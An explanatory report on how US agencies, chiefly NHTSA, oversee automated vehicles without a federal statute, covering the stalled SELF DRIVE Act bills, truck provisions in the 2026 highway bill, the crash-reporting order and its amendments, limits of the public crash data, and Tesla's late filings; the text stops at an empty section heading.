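# How AI oversight proceeds when comprehensive legislation stalls and agencies act alone

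## United States car safety law and the failed bills on automated vehicles

In agency-led oversight, existing agencies supervise a new technology under older statutes. Automated vehicles are a long-running American example. Members of Congress have introduced bills to set national rules for them since 2017, but none has become law. Companies have still put driverless taxis on public streets, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, supervises them with powers that date from 1966. Congress has also passed no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, and federal agencies have begun to apply older laws to it. Oversight of automated vehicles goes back further and has produced crash reports, recalls, audits and policy changes, so it offers some evidence of how agency-led oversight turns out.

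### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers and regulators classify driving technology on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0, where the car gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency, to Level 5, where the car could drive itself anywhere. The most important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the technology steers and controls speed while a human must supervise. For example, a family car on the highway holds its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upward, the technology does the whole driving task in at least some conditions and is usually called an automated driving system. Level 3 cars, which first appeared in 2021, hand control back to the human when those limited conditions end. A robotaxi with nobody at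 the wheel is Level 4 rather than Level 5 because it works only within certain areas or conditions. Nobody sells a Level 5 car, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

### The 1966 Vehicle Safety Act

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 makes the federal government responsible for issuing vehicle safety standards. NHTSA makes these binding rules on vehicle performance after public notice and comment. They cover brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and much else. NHTSA estimates that its standards saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019. This is the agency's estimate of its own work, but the Congressional Research Service also credits seat belts, airbags and stability control with part of the long-term decline in road deaths.

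The Act requires NHTSA to state each standard "in objective terms", and courts enforce this strictly, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. In practice, a standard tends to be a list of equipment or a numerical test. This works for seat belts, but it is much harder to write such a test for judgment in traffic.

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a car meets the federal safety standards, and no official approves it before it goes on sale. Most of the standards assume a human driver, and none includes a test of how well a computer does the whole driving task. A company can therefore add sensors and software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals and still comply. Most Level 4 fleets on American roads have taken this route, and federal law never required them to show that the software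 could drive.

The Act relies on recalls after vehicles are sold rather than approval beforehand. If a vehicle or its equipment has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, the maker must carry out a recall, which means notifying the owners and paying for the remedy. This applies even if the vehicle meets every standard. The defect can be in the software, in which case the remedy may be an over-the-air update. NHTSA can demand information from companies, as it did in 2021 when it ordered them to report certain crashes. It can also open investigations, which generally take 4 to 18 months, and require a recall if the maker has not begun one. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body, also investigates some crashes, but it can only recommend changes.

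A vehicle without a steering wheel or other manual controls violates several safety standards, so its maker must petition NHTSA for an exemption to sell it. The exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By July 2025 NHTSA had granted one such exemption for an automated vehicle. A separate exemption, for vehicles that companies import for noncommercial purposes, covered 347 vehicles with automated technology between 2016 and 2024. Neither exemption allows mass production, which is why the bills repeatedly address the cap.

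States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance rules, while the federal government regulates the vehicle. This division made sense when the driver and the car were separate. An automated driving system is both equipment and the driver, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it.

The Act bars states from keeping a standard that differs from a federal one for the same aspect of performance. This displacement of state law, called preemption, applies only where a federal standard is in force. By July 2025, NHTSA had finished only one rule on automated vehicles, which dealt with protecting occupants in a crash. States filled much of the gap, and 34 had passed some law on automated vehicles by June 2025.

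Those state laws differ widely. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten jurisdictions and sorts most of them into three models. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with police, a formal self-certification and reports after deployment. California, Texas and the District of Columbia are among those that require a permit before a vehicle operates. The Texas permit dates only from September 2025 and has brief conditions, while California has separate permits for each phase of testing and deployment. A company with a national fleet has to satisfy all of these laws, and in a 2025 industry survey the paper cites, more than 93 percent of chief executives named a federal framework as the most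 important step toward safe deployment. Executives have an obvious interest in that answer, but it explains who has pushed for federal bills and why nearly all the major ones have included limits on state power.

### From the SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 to 2025

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 (H.R. 3388) came closest to becoming law. It would have barred states from regulating automated vehicles in certain ways, ordered NHTSA to write new safety standards, and raised the exemption cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year. Manufacturers would have had to tell buyers what their systems could and could not do, and a council would have advised the Secretary of Transportation. The House passed the bill by voice vote, which normally means there is little organized opposition.

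The Senate's own bill, the AV START Act (S. 1885), would also have limited state regulation and widened exemptions. In return, manufacturers would have had to submit safety evaluation reports to the Secretary of Transportation, who would have had to set up a technical committee and review existing standards. The Senate commerce committee approved the bill, but Dianne Feinstein and several other Democratic senators objected in a March 2018 letter that it would override state safety rules even if federal standards never followed. Senate leaders never scheduled a floor vote, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

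That objection is to the structure of the bargain, not a drafting detail. Companies would get relief from state rules soon after enactment, while the public would have to wait for federal standards from NHTSA, which takes years to write a rule and might not finish. Anyone who doubts that the agency will finish the standards has reason to prefer the existing patchwork, however much it burdens industry.

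Sponsors reintroduced the SELF DRIVE Act in 2020 (H.R. 8350) and 2021 (H.R. 3711), but neither version became law. The Autonomous Vehicle Acceleration Act (S. 1798), a narrower Senate bill, followed in 2025. It would require the Secretary of Transportation to address the regulatory barriers that a department research center listed in 2016, and to write a roadmap for the commercial use of Level 4 and 5 vehicles.

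Congress took smaller steps on automated vehicles in these years, but none set requirements for what a company's vehicle had to be able to do. The highway laws of 2015 and 2021 funded grants that supported some automated-vehicle projects, and the 2021 law ordered research on systems that monitor whether drivers are paying attention. Statements accompanying two later spending laws included requests for regular reports from NHTSA on automated vehicles.

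### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In January 2026 Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft of a new SELF DRIVE Act. Latta introduced it on February 5 as H.R. 7390. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), which a subcommittee took up on February 10, gives the fullest account of what the bill would do.

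Its main new idea was to bar companies from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, the hazard analyses behind the design, and the company's own criteria for acceptable performance. It would also have to explain how the vehicle achieves listed competencies, including detecting pedestrians and cyclists, responding to emergency vehicles and school buses, obeying local traffic law, and stopping safely when it cannot continue. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to turn the requirement into a formal safety standard. If it missed the deadline, the only stated consequence was that the Secretary would send Congress a report explaining why.

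Manufacturers would still self-certify under the bill. They would write the safety case, judge whether it was sufficient and give it to NHTSA if asked. At a January hearing, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that the bill did not require companies to submit safety cases routinely (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

Sidley raised a different problem, enforcement. The competencies in the January draft depended on words such as "appropriately", "sufficient" and "likely", which fit poorly with the 1966 requirement for objective terms. If NHTSA found a safety case inadequate and the maker disagreed, the two could end up arguing over what those words mean. The February text allows, but does not require, the Secretary to define the competencies further through safety standards, which could supply some of the missing precision. However, a fixed numerical test would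 be easy to enforce but would capture only a small part of what driving involves.

The bill would have stopped states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of an automated vehicle once its maker had developed a safety case. States could have kept their rules on traffic, registration, inspection, insurance and congestion, and people could still have sued under common law. Because the limit on states covered prohibitions on sale and introduction, Sidley thought a state might still be able to revoke the operating license of a fleet already on its roads. Perhaps more important, the limit would have applied once the maker had a safety case, even if NHTSA had not yet issued its standard, so the senators' 2018 complaint would have applied to this text almost unchanged.

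The bill's data provisions also drew objections. It would have set up a national repository of serious crashes, defined as those involving a death, an injury that sent someone to hospital, an airbag deployment, a police report, a towed vehicle or a collision with someone outside a car, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Makers would have had to report each crash within 30 days, or within 10 days of learning of it, whichever was later. They would also have had to report each quarter how many miles their vehicles had driven with the system engaged, for five years unless the Secretary extended the requirement by two. The mileage reports would have improved on a list of incidents by making it possible to calculate crash rates. In exchange, NHTSA's existing reporting order would have stopped applying to automated driving systems, and states could no longer have required makers to send them reports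 on the same crashes. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted data on vehicles that stop unexpectedly and get in the way of first responders, most of which the repository would have missed. Some Waymo robotaxis had done this during a blackout in San Francisco.

The bill would also have barred federal standards from requiring manual controls in a vehicle built only for driverless operation, provided that a passenger could order it to stop safely and then get out. It would have allowed NHTSA to let companies carry paying passengers in vehicles that did not meet the standards, as part of testing, with limits to prevent deployment from being passed off as testing. The bill kept the cap of 2,500 exemptions, but a separate draft from Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would have raised it to 90,000.

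The subcommittee approved H.R. 7390 on February 10 by 12 votes to 11. Some press reports described this as a full committee vote, but the action log in The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records it as the subcommittee's. Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no. Every Democrat on the panel opposed the bill, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026), mainly because they thought it was too early to override state safety powers. Smart Cities Dive adds that some found the reporting requirements too weak. Labor unions also opposed the bill, while an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers lobbied for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Despite the close vote, Dingell predicted that a bipartisan framework would become law, and Guthrie agreed that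 the text needed more time.

Driver assistance got lighter treatment. The same subcommittee considered the Know Before You Drive Act (H.R. 7377), which would bar manufacturers from marketing driver assistance in a way that leads a reasonable person to think the car drives itself, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). Guthrie's Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), a general bill on NHTSA's programs, later passed the full committee 48 to 1, as Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reported. A May draft of that bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) includes sections on consumer education about automation and on information for buyers of partially automated cars. The package did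 not include H.R. 7390.

### Automated trucks and the highway bill

Legislation on automated trucks followed a separate path because the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee oversees the operation of commercial vehicles, while Energy and Commerce oversees vehicle safety in general. On May 22, 2026, the transportation committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion bill to renew federal highway and transit programs. The bill contained the first federal framework for automated trucks and buses to win committee approval. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the provisions in detail, though only the committee, not the full House, had voted.

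The truck provisions adopt the safety case from H.R. 7390 but make it stricter in one respect. The Transportation Department would have two years to issue a standard requiring makers to show that an automated truck performs at least as safely as a vehicle with a human driver. Under H.R. 7390, makers would only have to show that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety", by criteria they choose themselves. The human benchmark at least gives the regulator a basis for comparison, though much would depend on which human drivers and roads the department chose.

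The bill would also require a human operator on board when an automated truck or bus carries mainly children or hazardous materials that need a warning placard. Staff who monitor or drive vehicles remotely would need commercial qualifications, would have to be in the United States, and would count their monitoring time toward the legal limit on driving hours. A committee with members from labor, industry, police, insurers and safety groups would recommend further rules, including how many trucks one remote worker may oversee. The bill would keep existing preemption for truck safety and confirm that it extends to automated trucks. It would also write the incident reporting required by the reporting order for automated driving systems into formal rules, whereas H.R. 7390 would end that order. Some of the text came from an earlier trucking bill, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, including, according to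 Rep. Fong's office, a provision for a flashing beacon on the cab in place of the warning triangles a driver would set out on the road.

These terms gave both sides more than the passenger-car bill did, and the committee vote reflects that. Safety advocates still objected that the bill would open the way to a rapid rollout of untested vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). But the bill was held up mostly for reasons unrelated to automation.

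The existing highway law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. In mid-July the committee's chair, Sam Graves, postponed the House vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). Fuel taxes no longer cover the cost of federal road programs, and Wilson attributes the delay largely to reluctance to explain the resulting debt to voters before the midterm elections (*What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, 2026). Congress instead extended the old programs to December 11, by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026).

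### Where the bills stood in December 2026

In early December 2026 there was still no federal statute on the safety of automated vehicles. H.R. 7390 had stalled in committee, and its own deadline for the crash repository, September 30, 2026, had already passed. Peters and colleagues reported in June that members had reached no bipartisan agreement on the bill, although the committee's leaders still hoped to attach it to the highway bill. They also wrote that the Senate commerce committee was reportedly preparing a bill to cover both cars and trucks. The highway bill was still upcoming on December 2, according to Wood (2026), in *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding*. Congress had only a handful of working days before the December 11 funding deadline, and another short extension looked the most likely outcome, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December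 deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transportation committee, has said that negotiators will not start from scratch on the highway bill, so the truck provisions have a fair chance of coming back. H.R. 7390 has worse prospects in its February form because Democrats voted against it as a bloc. Narrower bills may do better, such as Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards to keep automated vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

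NHTSA has not waited for Congress, and by July the administration was working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The passenger-car bills ran into a disagreement over state power, and the truck provisions, which had overwhelming support in committee, were held up by an argument about fuel taxes. The lack of a statute therefore does not simply reflect a decision by Congress to leave the technology alone.

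### Durable, legitimate and effective

One test of how well older law can substitute for a new statute is whether the oversight it provides is durable, meaning that it can survive elections, budget cuts and court challenges. For automated vehicles, this includes whether companies would still have to report their crashes under a president who wanted the reporting to stop.

Oversight is legitimate if it rests on lawful authority, open procedure and accountability to elected officials and the public. An agency can meet some of these conditions but not others, for instance by acting within its statute but settling matters with a company in private. When NHTSA presses a manufacturer to change its driving software, could an outsider find out what legal power the agency used and who answers for the decision?

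Effectiveness, the most practical of the three tests, means finding hazards, getting companies to correct them in time, and deterring new ones. If a fleet of robotaxis keeps making the same dangerous mistake, effectiveness depends on how many people get hurt before a working fix reaches every car.

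## Crash reporting by order and what the data show

NHTSA can investigate only the hazards it hears about, and until 2021 it had poor sources on automated driving. Manufacturers sent the agency "early warning" reports under an older regulation, but only once a quarter, and they had to include a death only if someone had alleged a defect. Small manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and most companies that only operated automated vehicles did not have to report anything. The reports also did not identify which vehicles had automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 paper justifying the newer reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01.

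### The legal basis and the companies covered

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued on June 29 of that year, rests on 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), a section of federal vehicle safety law that lets the agency order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions." The agency reasons that driving software is "motor vehicle equipment" under that law and that makers must recall equipment with a safety defect, so it may demand the information it needs to check whether they are meeting that duty. The order does not set a standard for how well a vehicle must drive, and NHTSA issued it without the public notice and comment that a safety standard requires. The statutory wording is broad, but that does not settle how far a court would let the agency stretch it.

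The order binds only the companies that NHTSA lists and serves with a copy. NHTSA first sent it to 108 companies, including carmakers and robotics, electronics, AI, ride-hailing and software companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By 2026 the list had 106 names. The order does not require car owners to report crashes, and it does not require a start-up to do so until NHTSA adds it to the list.

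### Which crashes count

A company must report a crash only if it meets several conditions. The crash must happen on a publicly accessible road in the United States and involve a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle does not have to touch anything. When a robotaxi brakes abruptly and the truck behind it swerves into a parked car, the robotaxi counts as involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed to the crash.

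The automation must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A serious enough crash is therefore still reportable if the driver switched off driver assistance ten seconds before impact. NHTSA chose this window to allow for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers' confusion about whether the car is steering. In 2023 the agency widened the definition of "engaged" to cover failed attempts to switch the system on.

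Severity then determines whether the company must report a crash, and how fast. The most serious group has always included deaths, injuries that send someone to a hospital, and crashes involving a "vulnerable road user". This term covers anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Airbag deployments also count for both kinds of technology. These criteria apply regardless of which vehicle's airbag deployed or whose passenger was hurt.

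The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash, not from the crash itself. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer's phone call, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company has not verified the information. Industry groups criticized this definition in 2021, asking what would happen if a production-line worker read about a crash at home. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2021) answered that none of the critics had described a real case like this, and that the agency would use discretion if one arose. The agency wanted to hear of allegations before companies spent an indefinite time investigating them.

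That is a sensible rule for an early warning, but as a side effect, a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data will learn of more crashes, and so have to report more, than one that waits for customers to complain. The order does not require companies to look for crashes, although NHTSA expects them to investigate safety incidents with reasonable diligence.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty. In the 2025 version of the order, the maximum is $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue to obtain the missing answers.

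### The 2021, 2023 and 2025 versions

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) only moved filing to a new website. The second and third amendments changed what companies must report. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) split the urgent reports into two groups with different deadlines. The lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023) explained in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that this was partly a response to industry concerns. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) removed some crashes from the reporting requirement.

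| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | June 29, 2021 | May 15, 2023 | June 16, 2025 |
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved | 1 day if involved | 5 days, only if struck |
| Airbag deployment, no injury | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away, no injury: driver assistance | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
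| Tow-away, no injury: automated driving system | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Lesser crashes: automated driving system | Monthly, any damage | Monthly, any damage | Monthly, if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| Month with no crashes | Company must still file | Company must still file | No filing |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each files | Each files | One files, unless another has different facts |
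| Top penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |
| Due to end | June 29, 2024 | April 5, 2026 | April 24, 2028 |

The 2025 version no longer requires manufacturers to report some driver-assistance crashes that the 2023 version covered. Suppose a car with driver assistance switched on drifts out of its lane and hits a guardrail. Nobody is hurt and no airbag inflates, but a tow truck takes the car away. The owner calls the manufacturer on March 3. Under the 2023 version, the manufacturer had to report the crash by March 8. Under the 2025 version, it doesn't have to report the crash, because the tow-away criterion and the monthly reports of lesser crashes now apply only to automated driving systems. If the manufacturer later hears that a passenger went to the hospital, it then has five days to report.

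Now suppose a driverless taxi hits the same guardrail with the same result. Its company must report by March 8 under both versions.

The new wording on vulnerable road users also exempts some robotaxi crashes from reporting. For example, a robotaxi might stop hard for a pedestrian who has stepped off the curb, and the car behind might scratch its bumper. In 2023 the company had to report this within a day if someone alleged that the pedestrian had contributed to the crash. Since June 2025 it has not had to report it at all, because neither car hit the pedestrian, the damage is below $1,000 and the other car hit the robotaxi. Most such crashes are probably the following driver's fault, but a robotaxi that brakes for no good reason would cause the same kind of crash, and NHTSA would now see fewer of them.

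### Reasons for the 2025 changes

The changes came with an Automated Vehicle Framework that the Transportation Department announced in April 2025. The framework aimed to speed up deployment and keep the country competitive with China, according to Sedgwick (2025), a claims management firm. A proposal in late 2024 had reportedly called for scrapping the order entirely, so the amended version kept more of it than some people in the industry had hoped.

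NHTSA defended the longer deadline on practical grounds. One-day reports forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to phone NHTSA after a notable crash. Duplicate reports had added little and had sometimes misled staff into thinking a new crash had occurred. These are good reasons, and an investigator seems to lose little by waiting until day five for a form about a crash that the company has already described by phone.

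The case for dropping crashes from the reporting requirement is weaker. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explained that minor collisions were less likely to give the agency something to act on, and that it had kept the types of report that had most informed its investigations. The agency also wanted more oversight of systems that do all the driving. But a driver-assistance car that leaves its lane and needs a tow has shown a failure that could kill someone on a different road. Counting the past investigations that relied on tow-away reports would help settle whether NHTSA can do without them. The agency can still learn of such crashes from owners' complaints and the press, but it issued the order because such sources were inconsistent.

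The savings were modest in money terms. NHTSA estimates that the industry now spends 19,208 hours a year on the order, down from 31,319. It puts the labor cost at about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company. The Texas transportation department and the main carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, questioned the agency's estimates, which assume that an average report takes two hours. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small for a large carmaker, though perhaps noticeable for a start-up.

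Industry groups had asked for many of these changes years earlier. In 2021, several proposed that NHTSA ignore crashes below a damage threshold such as $250 or $1,000. The agency disagreed then but adopted a $1,000 threshold, with exceptions, four years later. But it has kept the broad definitions of a crash and of notice in every version of the order, and in 2026 it refused a request to drop driver assistance systems, because reports on these systems had informed "numerous" investigations.

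Critics on the other side also got little in 2026. Organizations that raised concerns about the public data included the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the transportation departments of Virginia and Texas, and Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products. Consumer Reports and others also raised concerns about the order's definitions. Commenters asked for data on mileage and near misses, more detail on road conditions, and independent checks of what companies report. NHTSA made no changes. It replied that most of the proposals would alter the order's scope, and that the public might have another chance to comment if the agency proposed to turn the order into a regulation.

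### Expiry and the 2026 paperwork renewal

The current version, which runs from April 24, 2025, will expire on April 24, 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. Both previous times, the agency issued a new version before the old one expired.

The order also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to get OMB's permission before collecting this kind of information, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB gave the order a six-month emergency approval on June 30, 2021, one day after NHTSA applied, and a three-year approval on March 6, 2023.

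NHTSA began the renewal on March 4, 2026, just before those three years were up, and described the collection as "currently approved." In its next notice, published on May 26, it described the collection as "previously approved" and asked for a three-year "reinstatement." The change of wording suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. The public had until late June to send comments to OMB, which then had to decide.

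Companies kept filing reports in the meantime, including reports of crashes in September 2026. But if the approval did lapse and NHTSA tried to fine a company for missing a report during the gap, the company could argue that it did not have to file. The episode also shows that an administration could end the reporting without a vote in Congress or a public NHTSA proceeding to repeal anything. It could let the three-year term run out, or OMB could decline to approve the paperwork.

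A regulation would be harder to undo, because the agency would have to go through notice and comment again to remove it. NHTSA is planning one. The highway bill would also require one, but only for automated driving systems.

### What the public can see

NHTSA began releasing the reports in June 2022, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, and now updates the files every month. Each public report lists the company that filed it, the vehicle's make, model and model year, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and, in many cases, a short account of what happened. NHTSA removes the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy.

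The order lets companies claim only three items as confidential business information: the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. In the narrative, they are supposed to mark only the confidential parts. They must also send NHTSA a justification, but the agency withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

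Unfortunately, an outsider would want these three items most. Without them, a reader may know that a certain model hit a pedestrian in May but not which software was driving, whether the company meant it to work on that road, or how the crash unfolded. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November on new filings that showed one of Tesla's two driver-assistance products in use, and noted that the redactions limit what the public can learn. NHTSA sees the full reports, so redaction does not stop it from finding a defect. But redaction makes it harder for researchers, journalists and state officials to judge whether the agency has missed one, and NHTSA has told states that it cannot give them the confidential parts either.

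### What the counts show

The first public release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes of cars using driver assistance, in which six people died. Tesla reported 273 of these crashes and Honda 90. The release also listed 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Waymo reported 62 of them, and 108 of the 130 caused no injury.

The number of reports has grown a great deal since then. In 2026 NHTSA expected to receive about 3,704 first reports a year on driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving systems. It expected 2,810 of the automated-driving reports to involve crashes serious enough for the five-day deadline and the other 2,615 to come in monthly. The agency found that its driver-assistance forecast matched what it had been receiving under the 2025 rules.

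These totals are not a fair comparison of driverless vehicles and driver assistance, although they make driverless vehicles look worse. Driver assistance is installed in millions of cars, while most automated driving systems run in company fleets in particular cities. The comparison fails for several reasons, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, explains most of them.

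The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 20. If the first company's vehicles drove 50 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 10. Nobody could calculate these rates from NHTSA's files.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi records its surroundings, and the company that owns it watches it closely. A privately owned car may record little, and its manufacturer may never learn that driver assistance was on when it crashed. Manufacturers whose driver-assistance cars have good data links will therefore report more crashes than those whose cars don't. This probably explains part of Tesla's large share in 2022, although Tesla's systems may also have been used more or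 crashed more, and the counts don't show how much each factor contributed.

The reporting thresholds also differ. A robotaxi company must report a scrape against a pole, but a manufacturer of driver-assistance systems need not report a wrecked car if no airbag inflates and nobody goes to the hospital. The 2025 changes widened this gap and made crash counts from before and after them hard to compare. If reports of driver-assistance crashes fell after June 2025, the cars might have become safer, or manufacturers might have stopped reporting crashes that met only the old tow-away test.

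The data also contain errors and duplicates. One crash can produce an initial report and several updates, or reports from more than one company. NHTSA gives matching reports a common number, but this fails when a company enters the vehicle identification number incorrectly or leaves it out. Some companies have also filed driver-assistance crashes as automated-driving crashes, and vice versa. NHTSA has been working with them to correct these errors.

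Severity labels also need careful reading. In September 2026, a Tesla Model Y driving itself in Dallas with two riders went over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles per hour. One rider said they had sought medical care. The incident was recorded as a crash with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. This follows the rules, which require only an allegation, but a count of hospitalizations would give the incident the same weight as a collision that broke a passenger's leg.

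NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning tool rather than a way to compare companies, so it does not regard the missing mileage as a flaw. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This position is reasonable for finding defects, since three reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses would justify an inquiry however many miles the fleet had covered. But the agency also has to decide where to look first, and without mileage it cannot easily tell a company with an unusual problem from one with a large fleet. It also cannot use the data to determine whether driverless cars crash less than humans do, which is the question most people ask about them.

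### Studies that add mileage

Researchers can try to answer that question if a company publishes its mileage. Waymo does, and its own staff produced the best-known comparisons. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided the crashes Waymo had reported under the order by the miles its cars had driven with no human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

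Finding a fair human crash rate was harder. Police records leave out many small crashes that a robotaxi company must report, so comparing all crashes would make robotaxis look worse than they should. The study therefore compared crashes with similar outcomes, such as a reported injury or an inflated airbag. It took the human figures from the areas where Waymo operates and adjusted the human injury figures upward because people do not report every injury crash to the police.

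Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a death or suspected serious injury. They had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

The choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, and I expect at least the direction of the result to hold. But Waymo employed the researchers and supplied the mileage, and outsiders cannot fully check the mileage or the redacted crash reports. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the study does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, careful driver in a new car. The study also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. American roads see a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected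 to cause fewer than one over that distance.

The results also apply only to Waymo. Researchers cannot make the same comparison for companies that do not publish their mileage, and the companies with the worst records have the least reason to publish. For driver assistance, researchers would need to know how many miles drivers covered with the system on and on what kinds of road, because people tend to use it on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. The mileage reports in the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have solved only part of the problem, because they covered only automated driving systems.

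### Tesla's late reports

This reporting system depends on companies filing on time. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The order in force for most of that period required companies to report a crash within one or five days of receiving notice of it. Tesla told the agency that the delays came from a data collection problem it had since fixed.

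A late report does not by itself prove a violation, because the deadline depends on when the company had notice. If Tesla's systems held crash data that no employee had looked at, Tesla and NHTSA could disagree about when notice began, although the order's definition covers information from any internal source, including the vehicle. At the 2025 rate, the penalty for a single report 150 days overdue could reach about $4.2 million. NHTSA also kept the right to enforce earlier versions of the order when it replaced them, so the 2025 changes did not excuse older failures. The agency has previously acted against the robotaxi company Cruise for filing an incomplete account of a 2023 crash.

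NHTSA looks for missing reports by comparing company filings with police reports, news stories and owner complaints. In 2026 it rejected calls for independent verification, partly because checking each report first would delay warnings. Checks before filing would cause that delay, but the agency could audit a sample of crashes afterward without delaying anything. Late reports matter more for software than for most car parts, because a company can change its driving software over the air in the months between a crash and the report. By the time NHTSA reads about the failure, the version that caused it may no longer be running on any car.

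## How Tesla investigations became recalls

The crash reports go to NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, whose staff decide whether a possible fault deserves a formal inquiry. Tesla's cases best show how the office works. Millions of cars carry the company's driver assistance, and NHTSA has taken its investigation of one Tesla system, Autopilot, from a first inquiry to a check on whether the recall worked.

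### From a complaint to a recall

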